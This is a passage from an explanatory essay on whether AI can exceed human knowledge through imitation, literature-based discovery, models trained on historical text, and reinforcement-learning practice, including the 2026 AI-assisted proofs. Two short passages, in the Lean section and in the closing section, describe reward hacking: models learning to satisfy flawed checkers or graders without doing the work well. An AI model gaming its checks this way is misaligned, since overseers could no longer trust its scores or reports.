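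Diversity mattered more than the amount of text. The total stayed at 10 million paragraphs while the number of experts varied. With only a few experts, the same false statements come up too often to cancel out.

### The chess experiment

In a 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on about a billion games that real people had played on the website Lichess. They trained small models to predict the next move. The models read each game as text that gave the moves and the result, and never saw the board or the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers rated the models by having each play 300 games against a standard chess program.

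At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95 percent against one rated 1000, so the first model was much better than any of the players it learned from. At a temperature of 1, it had no such advantage.

Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most popular move in a position is usually not a blunder. Lowering the temperature raised the share of the model's moves that matched the chess program's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in a few positions. Zhang's team thinks those positions explain most of the improvement.

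The model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. A 2000-rated player presumably finds moves that hardly any 1500-rated players consider, so a vote among 1500-rated players can't produce those moves.

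The researchers also found that stronger players' choices varied less in the same position. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They could only compare positions that come up often, mostly openings and endgames.

A rating of 1500 is about average on Lichess. The experiment shows that a model can beat every individual it learned from, but the improvement stopped far below the best human players. This is a discouraging sign for a model trained on human writing, since experts wrote much of the material worth learning from, and their remaining mistakes are less likely to be random.

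### Relying on the right source

A model can also do well by learning from different people about different subjects. Suppose a lawyer gets 90 percent of legal questions right but only 30 percent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 percent. Now suppose that each of them writes 90 percent of the text about their own subject. A model that copies them in proportion gets this share of the legal questions right:

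0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

The model does equally well on cryptography, so even at a temperature of 1 it scores 84 percent overall and beats the lawyer and the cryptographer, who each score 60 percent. Zhang's proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that every source writes about every subject equally often. If the lawyer and the cryptographer did that, the model would score 60 percent too.

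A model that relies on the right source can also overcome a shared misconception. Suppose one expert knows a fact and 50 other people all believe the same false version. If each of the 50 mentions the subject only 1 percent as often as the expert does, the true version appears in the model's training data twice as often as the false one. If they each mention it 10 percent as often, the false version appears five times as often as the true one. The balance therefore depends heavily on whether people who don't know a subject keep quiet about it.

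Abreu and colleagues divided the facts in their made-up world into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a few specialties. Each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. With enough experts, the model still became nearly perfect, and it was more accurate the more the experts kept to subjects they knew. However, the researchers seem to have drawn each expert's false beliefs separately, so some of this success may have come simply from errors canceling out.

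Real writing mostly has the right pattern, since lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. It also contains clues that these experiments leave out, such as an author's qualifications or a statement that a popular belief is wrong, and a model can learn to use them. But on some subjects, such as diets, people who know little write a lot.

### Combining what different people know

The hardest case is a question that no single source could answer. Suppose one author knows who a person's employer is, and another knows which city that employer is in. Neither could say which city the person's employer is in, but someone who had read both could.

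Abreu and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama and experts who each knew only one area. The model read 6 million paragraphs of single facts. It also read up to 80,000 sentences that joined two facts from the same area, which showed it what such questions look like. The researchers then asked it to join facts from different areas.

| What the model had | Correct answers |
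|---|---|
| Shortcuts only, such as guessing a common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Single facts and 80,000 joined facts | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts also in varied wording | 37% |
| Permission to write out the intermediate step | more than 60% |

The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so nearly all its errors came from failing to combine two of them. Its score rose steadily with the number of combined facts in its training data, but a single expert knows only a limited number of these. Varying the wording of the combined facts made no difference, and early experiments suggested that a larger model wouldn't help much either.

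Writing out the intermediate step helped most because it turned one hard question into two easy ones. The model first names the employer, which one expert knew, and then the city, which another knew. Current models routinely write out their reasoning before they answer, so the 34 percent probably understates what they can do. But they still have to find the right intermediate step. In this experiment the question makes that step obvious, whereas a researcher looking for a new treatment usually doesn't know which two facts to combine.

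Even the 5,000 areas of the made-up world form about 12.5 million pairs to try. Real fields form so many pairs that no specialist could master more than a tiny fraction of them.

### How far above people this reaches

Today's models are already superhuman in breadth, and relying on the right source for each question is enough to make a model so. A model that always relied on the right source would match the best available writer on every subject. That may be enough to make it what Bostrom calls weakly superintelligent.

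A model can become better at a task than anyone it learned from by canceling out their mistakes, but becoming better than the best person in the world is much harder. The best surgeons, for example, are few, and many of them learned from one another. If they all overlook the same thing, a model that takes a vote among them will overlook it too.

Combining knowledge comes closest to discovery because it can produce an answer that nobody has written down, but every piece of that answer must already be in the text. Abreu and colleagues say that their three categories don't cover "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues warn that their chess result is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert. Today's models have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, but their developers also trained them with reinforcement learning, so the proofs don't show what the models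 could have done through imitation alone.

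## Whether new discoveries can be drawn from old text

A reader can occasionally make a discovery by noticing that two published findings fit together. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote about "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that nobody has drawn because nobody has read both of the publications they follow from. If there is a lot of this knowledge, a machine that had read everything could find new things without doing experiments.

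### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson looked for cases where one group of papers linked A to B and another linked B to C, but nobody had connected A with C. His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress constricts the small arteries in the fingers and toes, which then turn white and go numb.

Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients often had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that constricted too readily. Papers on fish oil reported that it reduced all three. Swanson went through about 60 articles and found that the two groups of researchers almost never cited each other. Nobody seemed to have suggested in print that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, so Swanson proposed it in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986).

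DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a trial three years later. For 12 weeks, 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which, and the researchers tried to trigger attacks with cold water. Among patients with no underlying disease, cold water no longer triggered an attack at a later visit in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't improve. The trial supported Swanson's idea, but it was very small.

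His next well-known proposal, that magnesium might prevent migraines, had mixed results in trials. In one German trial in 1996, attacks fell by about 42 percent with magnesium and 16 percent with a placebo. Another trial the same year found no benefit.

You'd expect this kind of reasoning to give mixed results. If A affects B and B is involved in C, it doesn't follow that A helps with C, because the effect may be too small, or B may be a symptom of C rather than a cause. Reading gave Swanson a good hypothesis, but someone still had to test it by putting patients' hands in cold water.

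There are also many hypotheses of this kind. Suppose the papers on a disease mention 100 changes in the body, and each change appears in papers on 100 different substances. That gives up to 10,000 possible treatments for one disease. A computer can list them easily, and Swanson later helped write Arrowsmith, a program that finds the terms two literatures share. Choosing the few treatments that deserve a trial is harder.

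### When an AI makes the connection

AI systems now propose links like Swanson's, and some of those links have held up. For each one, it matters whether the system found a document that already stated the conclusion (retrieval) or worked the conclusion out from documents that didn't state it (inference).

It is easy to mistake retrieval for discovery. In October 2025, for example, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that this only meant he hadn't known of a solution. GPT-5 had done something useful by retrieving published papers that already solved them.

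The best-confirmed case of inference is probably baricitinib, an arthritis drug now also used against Covid-19. In early 2020 BenevolentAI, a London company, searched its database of relations between drugs, proteins and diseases, much of which software had extracted from scientific papers. Its researchers were looking for a drug that blocked AAK1, a protein that helps some viruses get into cells. The database had 378 such compounds, of which 47 were approved medicines, and six of those blocked AAK1 strongly. The researchers picked baricitinib because they expected it to work at a safe dose. In 2022 the RECOVERY trial, with more than 8,000 patients in hospital with Covid-19, found that 12 percent of those who received the drug died, compared with 14 percent of those who didn't.

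No paper could have reported that baricitinib treats Covid, because the disease was only weeks old. But people chose the protein to search for, AAK1, and the drug may have worked because it also reduces inflammation, as do other drugs that lowered Covid deaths. A doctor who had never heard of AAK1 might have tried it for that reason.

A more recent example is Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Biologists at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found that the DNA wraps itself in a protein shell and then takes a tail from one of several viruses, and that the tail determines which species it can enter. Before publishing this, they asked the co-scientist how the DNA spreads, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

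No published paper gave the whole answer, but New Scientist reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper in which the same team reported that these pieces of DNA steal viruses' tails. The remaining step was to realize that tails from different viruses would let the DNA enter different species. The system did infer something, but it had a good starting point and was given a question that had taken experts years to reach.

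### Models that stop at a date

When a model has trained on much of the web, it is hard to tell whether it has discovered something or retrieved it, because nobody can check every page. A cleaner method is to train a model only on text from before some date and see whether it can find things that people discovered later.

Tshitoyan and colleagues did a simple version of this in 2019 for thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. They trained a program on the abstracts of materials science papers published up to various years, and had it rank materials by how closely their names were associated with the word "thermoelectric". Materials in the top 50 were about eight times as likely as random materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. This is impressive for a program that only learned which words go together, but it predicts what researchers will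 study, which depends on fashion as well as on what works.

Several groups have since trained whole language models on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest one its developers knew of in April 2026. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answer to a question about the chance of a second world war was that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away".

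For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computation but trained on text from today's web. The twin did better on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 cut the gap roughly in half, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

They also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The models solved a few, all with either one simple line or a small change to an example. Larger models solved slightly more. In one case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.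 The step is tiny, but talkie can't have memorized the answer from an old book.

One difficulty is the quality of text transcribed from scans of old books. Ordinary transcription software makes so many mistakes that models learn from its output only about 30 percent as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises that figure to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which ruins the experiment.

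The other difficulty is leakage, in which later knowledge gets into the training text. A 1925 book may have a preface from 1960, or a library catalog may misdate a book. One version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

### A model from 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter about leakage. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English published from 1700 to 1913, with about two and a half passes through the text. To teach it to answer questions, they built the training answers almost entirely from words in the old source documents.

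Some modern facts still got into the training text. The model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the researchers traced this to a journal that began before 1913 but continued long afterward. The library had filed every volume under the journal's starting date.

To look for leaks, Luo's team asked models about 1,744 historical events. TypewriterLM gave a correct account with the right year for at most 0.1 percent of the events after its cutoff. But it did so for only 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff, so its training data may have included text about later events that it failed to recall. Talkie did so for 34.5 percent of the events before its own cutoff.

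A common way to check a model's training cutoff is to test whether it assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after that date than to descriptions of earlier ones. Both talkie and TypewriterLM show this drop. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found that the drop doesn't prove the cutoff worked. Another model also assigned lower probability to events in later years, even though its training data included the history used for the test.

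The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions in grade-school science, where guessing would get about 25 percent.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

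The scores are probably a little unfair to the old models. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from a different test, about everyday situations, in an old-fashioned style. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent. Even so, TypewriterLM barely beats guessing on the harder science questions.

### Could a model rediscover relativity?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the proposal and some early attempts at similar tests.

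Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it clues to the physics of the next two decades. When he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in quanta. For general relativity, he gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator who can't tell gravity from acceleration. The model mostly failed, and much of what it wrote only imitated the language of old physics books.

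Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that any language model could have come up with general relativity. In *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he argues that the theory can't have come from finding patterns in data, because there was very little relevant data. It can't have come from deduction either, because deduction starts from the theory's axioms and can't produce them. Einstein needed abduction, which means thinking up a hypothesis that would explain the facts if true. Zahavy thinks a model could probably do the mathematics once it had Einstein's assumptions, but couldn't come up with the assumptions. He suggests it would need something like a realistic simulation of the physical world to do that.

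The shortage of data can also support the opposite conclusion. If Einstein needed few new measurements, then most of what he needed was already in print. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Mathematicians had published the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein himself had published special relativity and the elevator idea, so a 1911 cutoff would include about half of his own work on the problem. He still needed the right idea about how to combine these results and ideas, but Zahavy doesn't show that only something with senses could have it.

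Physicists have also introduced new concepts just to make existing theories consistent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper on testing automated discovery systems, covers eight concepts behind the standard theory of particles. For four of them, the argument came first and the experiment years or decades later. Physicists proposed the charm quark, for example, because it would cancel out certain reactions that the theory otherwise predicted. A system that had only text but could do mathematics well might be able to make discoveries like this.

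An experiment described by 张 gives some support to Zahavy's doubts. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. As with Brahe's tables, finding the law would have improved the model's predictions. Instead, the model learned a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. Although this was a specialized model rather than a language model, the experiment shows that a model can learn to predict orbits without discovering why the planets move as they do.

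### Hiding the names

A cheaper test for inference uses a modern model and disguises the question. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns famous discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical terms.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a small test of this kind. The researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of competing explanations, two of which they had invented, and asked it to choose the explanation in each pair that reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair was dark energy and gray dust, as reasons that distant supernovae look faint. The model was given each pair 12 times. In one version the explanations kept their usual names, and in another the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless one.

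| Pair | Names given | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or gray dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

Without names, the model still got the relativity pair right, but on the other four pairs it was right in 17 of 48 trials. Guessing would get 50 percent, so the model seems to have relied on recognizing the episodes. The researchers think it recognized relativity from the formula, which contains (1 − v²)^(−1/2) whatever the letters stand for.

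The test is too small to show much about language models in general, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. The model was also far weaker than the best models, and replacing names can make a problem harder for people too. But the relativity result shows a weakness of disguised questions. The most tempting discoveries to test are the famous ones, which are also the easiest to recognize.

### Facts that appear only once

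Researchers can avoid both old scans and disguises by using recent discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* to find out what kind of training data helps a model discover things. They focused on "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

The idea comes from a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and ten of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird will be of a species not yet on the list is then about ten in 100. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a training set, many more true facts probably don't appear at all.

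Earlier work by Kalai and Vempala used this to explain why models make things up. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and most of those are false. Uzunoglu's team pointed out that discoveries are unseen statements too. They assume that a small share of unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a chance of being true somewhere between α and β. The number of discoveries for each false candidate must then lie between

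α / (1 − α) and β / (1 − β)

If every candidate has a one in four chance of being true, the model will produce three false ones for each discovery. The researchers also derived an upper limit on how often the model makes a discovery:

chance of a discovery ≤ β × (m + c + s)

Here m is the monofact rate (the number of facts that appear once, divided by the number of training examples), c is how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and s is a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. With m at 0.2, β at 0.25, and c and s close to zero, at most 5 percent of the model's statements can be discoveries. A similar formula gives a lower limit, which also rises with m.

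To test this, they trained two open models, with 20 billion and 12 billion parameters, on entries from November 2024 in a public database of materials. They then tested the models on materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Both models' original training data ended before then. Each model was given the elements in a material, some of its properties and the arrangement of its atoms (but not which atom is which), and had to produce the exact formula. They counted a training example as a monofact if no other example had the same set of elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so neither would be a monofact if both were in the training data.

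They built equal-sized training sets in which the share of monofacts ranged from none to all. The table shows how often the larger model gave the correct formula at least once in 16 tries.

| Share of monofacts | Correct formula | Correct without the arrangement of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The score rose with the share of monofacts for both models, whether they got one try or 16. It also rose in a second task, where the models had to find the one change to a stretch of DNA that would alter its activity in three kinds of cells by given amounts. Letting the larger model reason for longer raised its scores on materials, but they still rose with the share of monofacts.

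More monofacts, which are combinations that appear only once in the training set, led to more discoveries even when the training sets were equally varied. The researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements and changed only how many combinations appeared once. Rare DNA examples also helped somewhat with materials, but only if the model had trained on materials as well.

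As the theory predicts, false answers also increased when the test materials came from the same database version as the training set. On the newer materials, almost everything the model proposed was absent from its training set, and more monofacts made a larger share of those proposals correct.

Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that the monofact rate is a key factor in how much a model can discover. The effect is moderate, at 6.5 percentage points between the two extremes, and most of it appears in the upper half of the range. The hints in the question mattered more. The best score fell from 27.8 to 13.9 percent when the researchers gave only the list of elements. The task was also to fill in a formula for a material that somebody had already described, which is much closer to finding the next entry in a table than to coming up with general relativity.

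Repetition helps models recall rare facts, but when Uzunoglu's team trained the model on the same examples three or five times, the benefit of monofacts disappeared. Extra passes helped when monofacts were rare, and a single pass worked best when they were common. Repeated training might therefore help a model remember obscure books but make it worse at drawing new conclusions from them, though nobody seems to have tested this with real books.

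### What a failure would show

If today's historical models can't find general relativity, that is very weak evidence about whether the written record of 1911 contained enough to find it, because these models are trained with so little computation. Training talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens took about 2 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The largest Llama 3 model took nearly 2,000 times as many. The 16,000 chips Meta used to train it could have trained talkie in under an hour.

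A model as small as talkie would be bad at advanced physics even if it had read modern textbooks, so its twin trained on modern text is a useful control. If the twin can't solve problems in general relativity after reading about the theory, nobody should expect models of talkie's generation to invent it.

The old text also has gaps that matter for this test. Einstein read mostly German, and one of the main papers on the mathematics he needed was in French. Both talkie and TypewriterLM trained on English. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13 percent comes from its collection of Royal Society papers.

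Failure is likely even for a very capable system. Thousands of physicists had access to the same journals as Einstein, and hardly any of them came close. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that the text was sufficient, and that a small model would fail 99 percent of the time even if it was. After seeing it fail, you should lower your estimate only to

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.7 percent

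We would learn much more from a success, provided that the training data included no later text and the questions didn't reveal the answer. Hla told the model about the elevator, which gave it one of Einstein's best ideas.

Larger historical models will make failures more informative, but the fixed supply of old text limits how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Today's models train on tens of trillions. A later cutoff would allow much more text, but it would also leave fewer discoveries to test and make leaks from after the cutoff harder to find.

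Testing many smaller discoveries would probably be better than testing one great one. Researchers could take a few hundred findings from the years after a cutoff, ranging from simple links like Swanson's to new theories, and count how many each model reaches. If larger models reached more of them, the trend would be informative even if no model reached relativity. Training the same models to reason through problems might also change the results a great deal, since the models that proved new theorems in 2026 were trained on solving problems as well as on text.

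## What practice adds to reading

A model that only imitates people may never get past what they collectively know, but one that practices can. DeepMind showed this in the board game Go by building one champion program that started with human games and then practiced, and another that learned by practice alone.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong Go players, until it guessed correctly 57 percent of the time. The program then improved by playing against itself, and during a game it also searched ahead through possible moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played its most famous move, the 37th of the second game.

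AlphaGo Zero, its successor, started from random parameters and the rules. Before each move it searched ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then made the network more likely to guess that move immediately, and better at predicting who would win. The improved network in turn made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

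The 100–0 score understates the value of human games as training data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports a fairer comparison, in which DeepMind trained a network of the new design on human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some of them.

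Few skills are as easy to practice as Go. A computer can play millions of complete games using only the rules, which also determine who won. When a program plays against itself, its opponent is always as strong as it is. Even if both sides move at random, one of them wins, so the program can learn from its first game. A program learning to prove theorems can't start this way, because writing random tokens will practically never produce a proof.

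### How a language model practices

A language model can practice on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with known answers or code that has to pass tests. One round of reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. The model writes, say, 16 attempts at the same problem. It samples its tokens at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
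3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward. If four attempts were right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a score A of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (Some versions also rescale these scores.)
4. The algorithm adjusts each parameter: new value = old value + η × A × ∂(ln p)/∂parameter, where p is the probability the model gave the whole attempt and η is the step size.

If A were 1, the last step would be the pretraining rule applied to the model's own attempt instead of a web page. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel therefore describes reinforcement learning as a way to generate synthetic data. Developers use computation to find good answers, then train the model to predict them.

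Learning from verdicts of right or wrong is slow. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, whereas pretraining corrects the model on every token. The algorithm also reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including lucky guesses and wrong turns that the model later fixed, so it takes many attempts to find out which steps helped. Patel notes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

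If all 16 attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. When each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, 99 percent of groups contain both successes and failures, but at 1 percent only 15 percent of groups do.

An untrained model choosing from 50,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10^94 chance of writing one particular 20-token answer, and accepting many different wordings would hardly help. Reading comes first because it raises the chance of success enough for practice to work.

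### Whether practice adds ability

Practice may add less than it seems to, because it strengthens things the model already does occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the same models before that training. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right, and varied k.

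The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Before practice | After practice |
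|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average share solved in one attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average share solved within 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Practice made the model much more reliable on problem A, but the model stopped using the approach that had occasionally solved problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new ways of reasoning.

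With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved in one test set. The starting model had solved 25 of these and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The results were similar for programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard.

Later work has disputed how general this is. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that after more than 2,000 training steps on varied tasks, a small model could solve some puzzles that its starting model never solved, however many attempts the researchers gave it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that practice can take a model beyond its starting point if the problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum. This is plausible because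 practice on easier problems can raise the chance of solving a harder one from almost nothing to a level where the model can start to learn from it.

The dispute also matters less for long tasks, because the chance of an error grows with each step. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 10-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a researcher who runs enough attempts will find that it already had the ability. It will solve a 100-step problem only about once in 10^30 attempts, which is more than anyone could run. If practice makes each step 99 percent reliable, the model will solve the 100-step problem 37 percent of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

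### The proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below x, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much larger than √x.

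Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved a weaker result, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to about x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring smaller factors, the earlier result allows an error of 10^21 in estimating that number, while the hypothesis allows only 10^12.

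Both reading and human guidance contributed to the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The argument builds on an older proof of a related theorem, but it had to replace one of that proof's tools, which doesn't exist for whole numbers.

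Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematics library confirmed that the code proves the right statement. They also ran several independent checkers, in case a flaw in one had let an invalid proof pass. Such flaws matter even more in training, since a model that practices against a checker learns to produce whatever the checker accepts.

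Earlier in November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, using its own research system and an unreleased Anthropic model. The conjecture says that if a polynomial with many yes-or-no inputs stays between 0 and 1 but varies noticeably, at least one input must have a fair amount of influence on its value. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the new proof guarantees an influence of about 1/d^6, where d is the polynomial's degree.

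This limits what quantum computers can do. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential part of the input, then the most influential part that remains, and continue until the rest hardly affects the answer. So on most inputs, it needs only moderately more reads than the quantum computer.

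*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) has since explained the proof in four main steps and related each to existing mathematics. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, thinks people would very likely have proved it given some more years. He doesn't know how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to the startup's research system.

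An AI doesn't always need expert guidance to produce new results. In October, OpenAI released more than 370 results, and Torres cites a report that most came from a single prompt. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She found the paper presenting the proof horribly written and called its central construction "some alien craziness", unlike the ones specialists use.

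By late November OpenAI had also proved that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n^(9/4), ignoring smaller factors. The proof rules out any faster method, and Aaronson (2026) says in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected ruling this out to be much easier than solving P versus NP. AI is now superhuman at discovery, at least in mathematics, and the limit Byrnes expected from imitation hasn't held back models that can also practice and check their work.

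Progress on ordinary work has also been fast, but it started from a much lower level. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. It also says that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code in 30 hours. Yet Fable 5.2 did worse than the professional on most of the freelance projects.

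### Skills that need practice in the world

One likely reason for this unevenness is that some work can be checked automatically and some can't. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no comparable tool can check whether a client will like a design. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most skills lack such a checker, and that even a datacenter full of automated AI researchers couldn't quickly become superhuman at them.

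Reed claims that AI gets good at what it can practice. Like DePue, Reed thinks the data for most jobs is missing, because people have written descriptions and advice but haven't recorded the work itself. Reed compares training a model on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

Reed also doubts that an isolated AI could simulate the missing practice, because it couldn't tell whether it was improving. On a well-known programming test, people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI that practiced against such a grader could keep raising its score without getting better at the job. For skills that depend on a market, Reed thinks the necessary information doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows what customers will choose until they choose it. So AI companies would have to deploy their models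 throughout the economy, which takes time. Reed admits that some of this is a guess.

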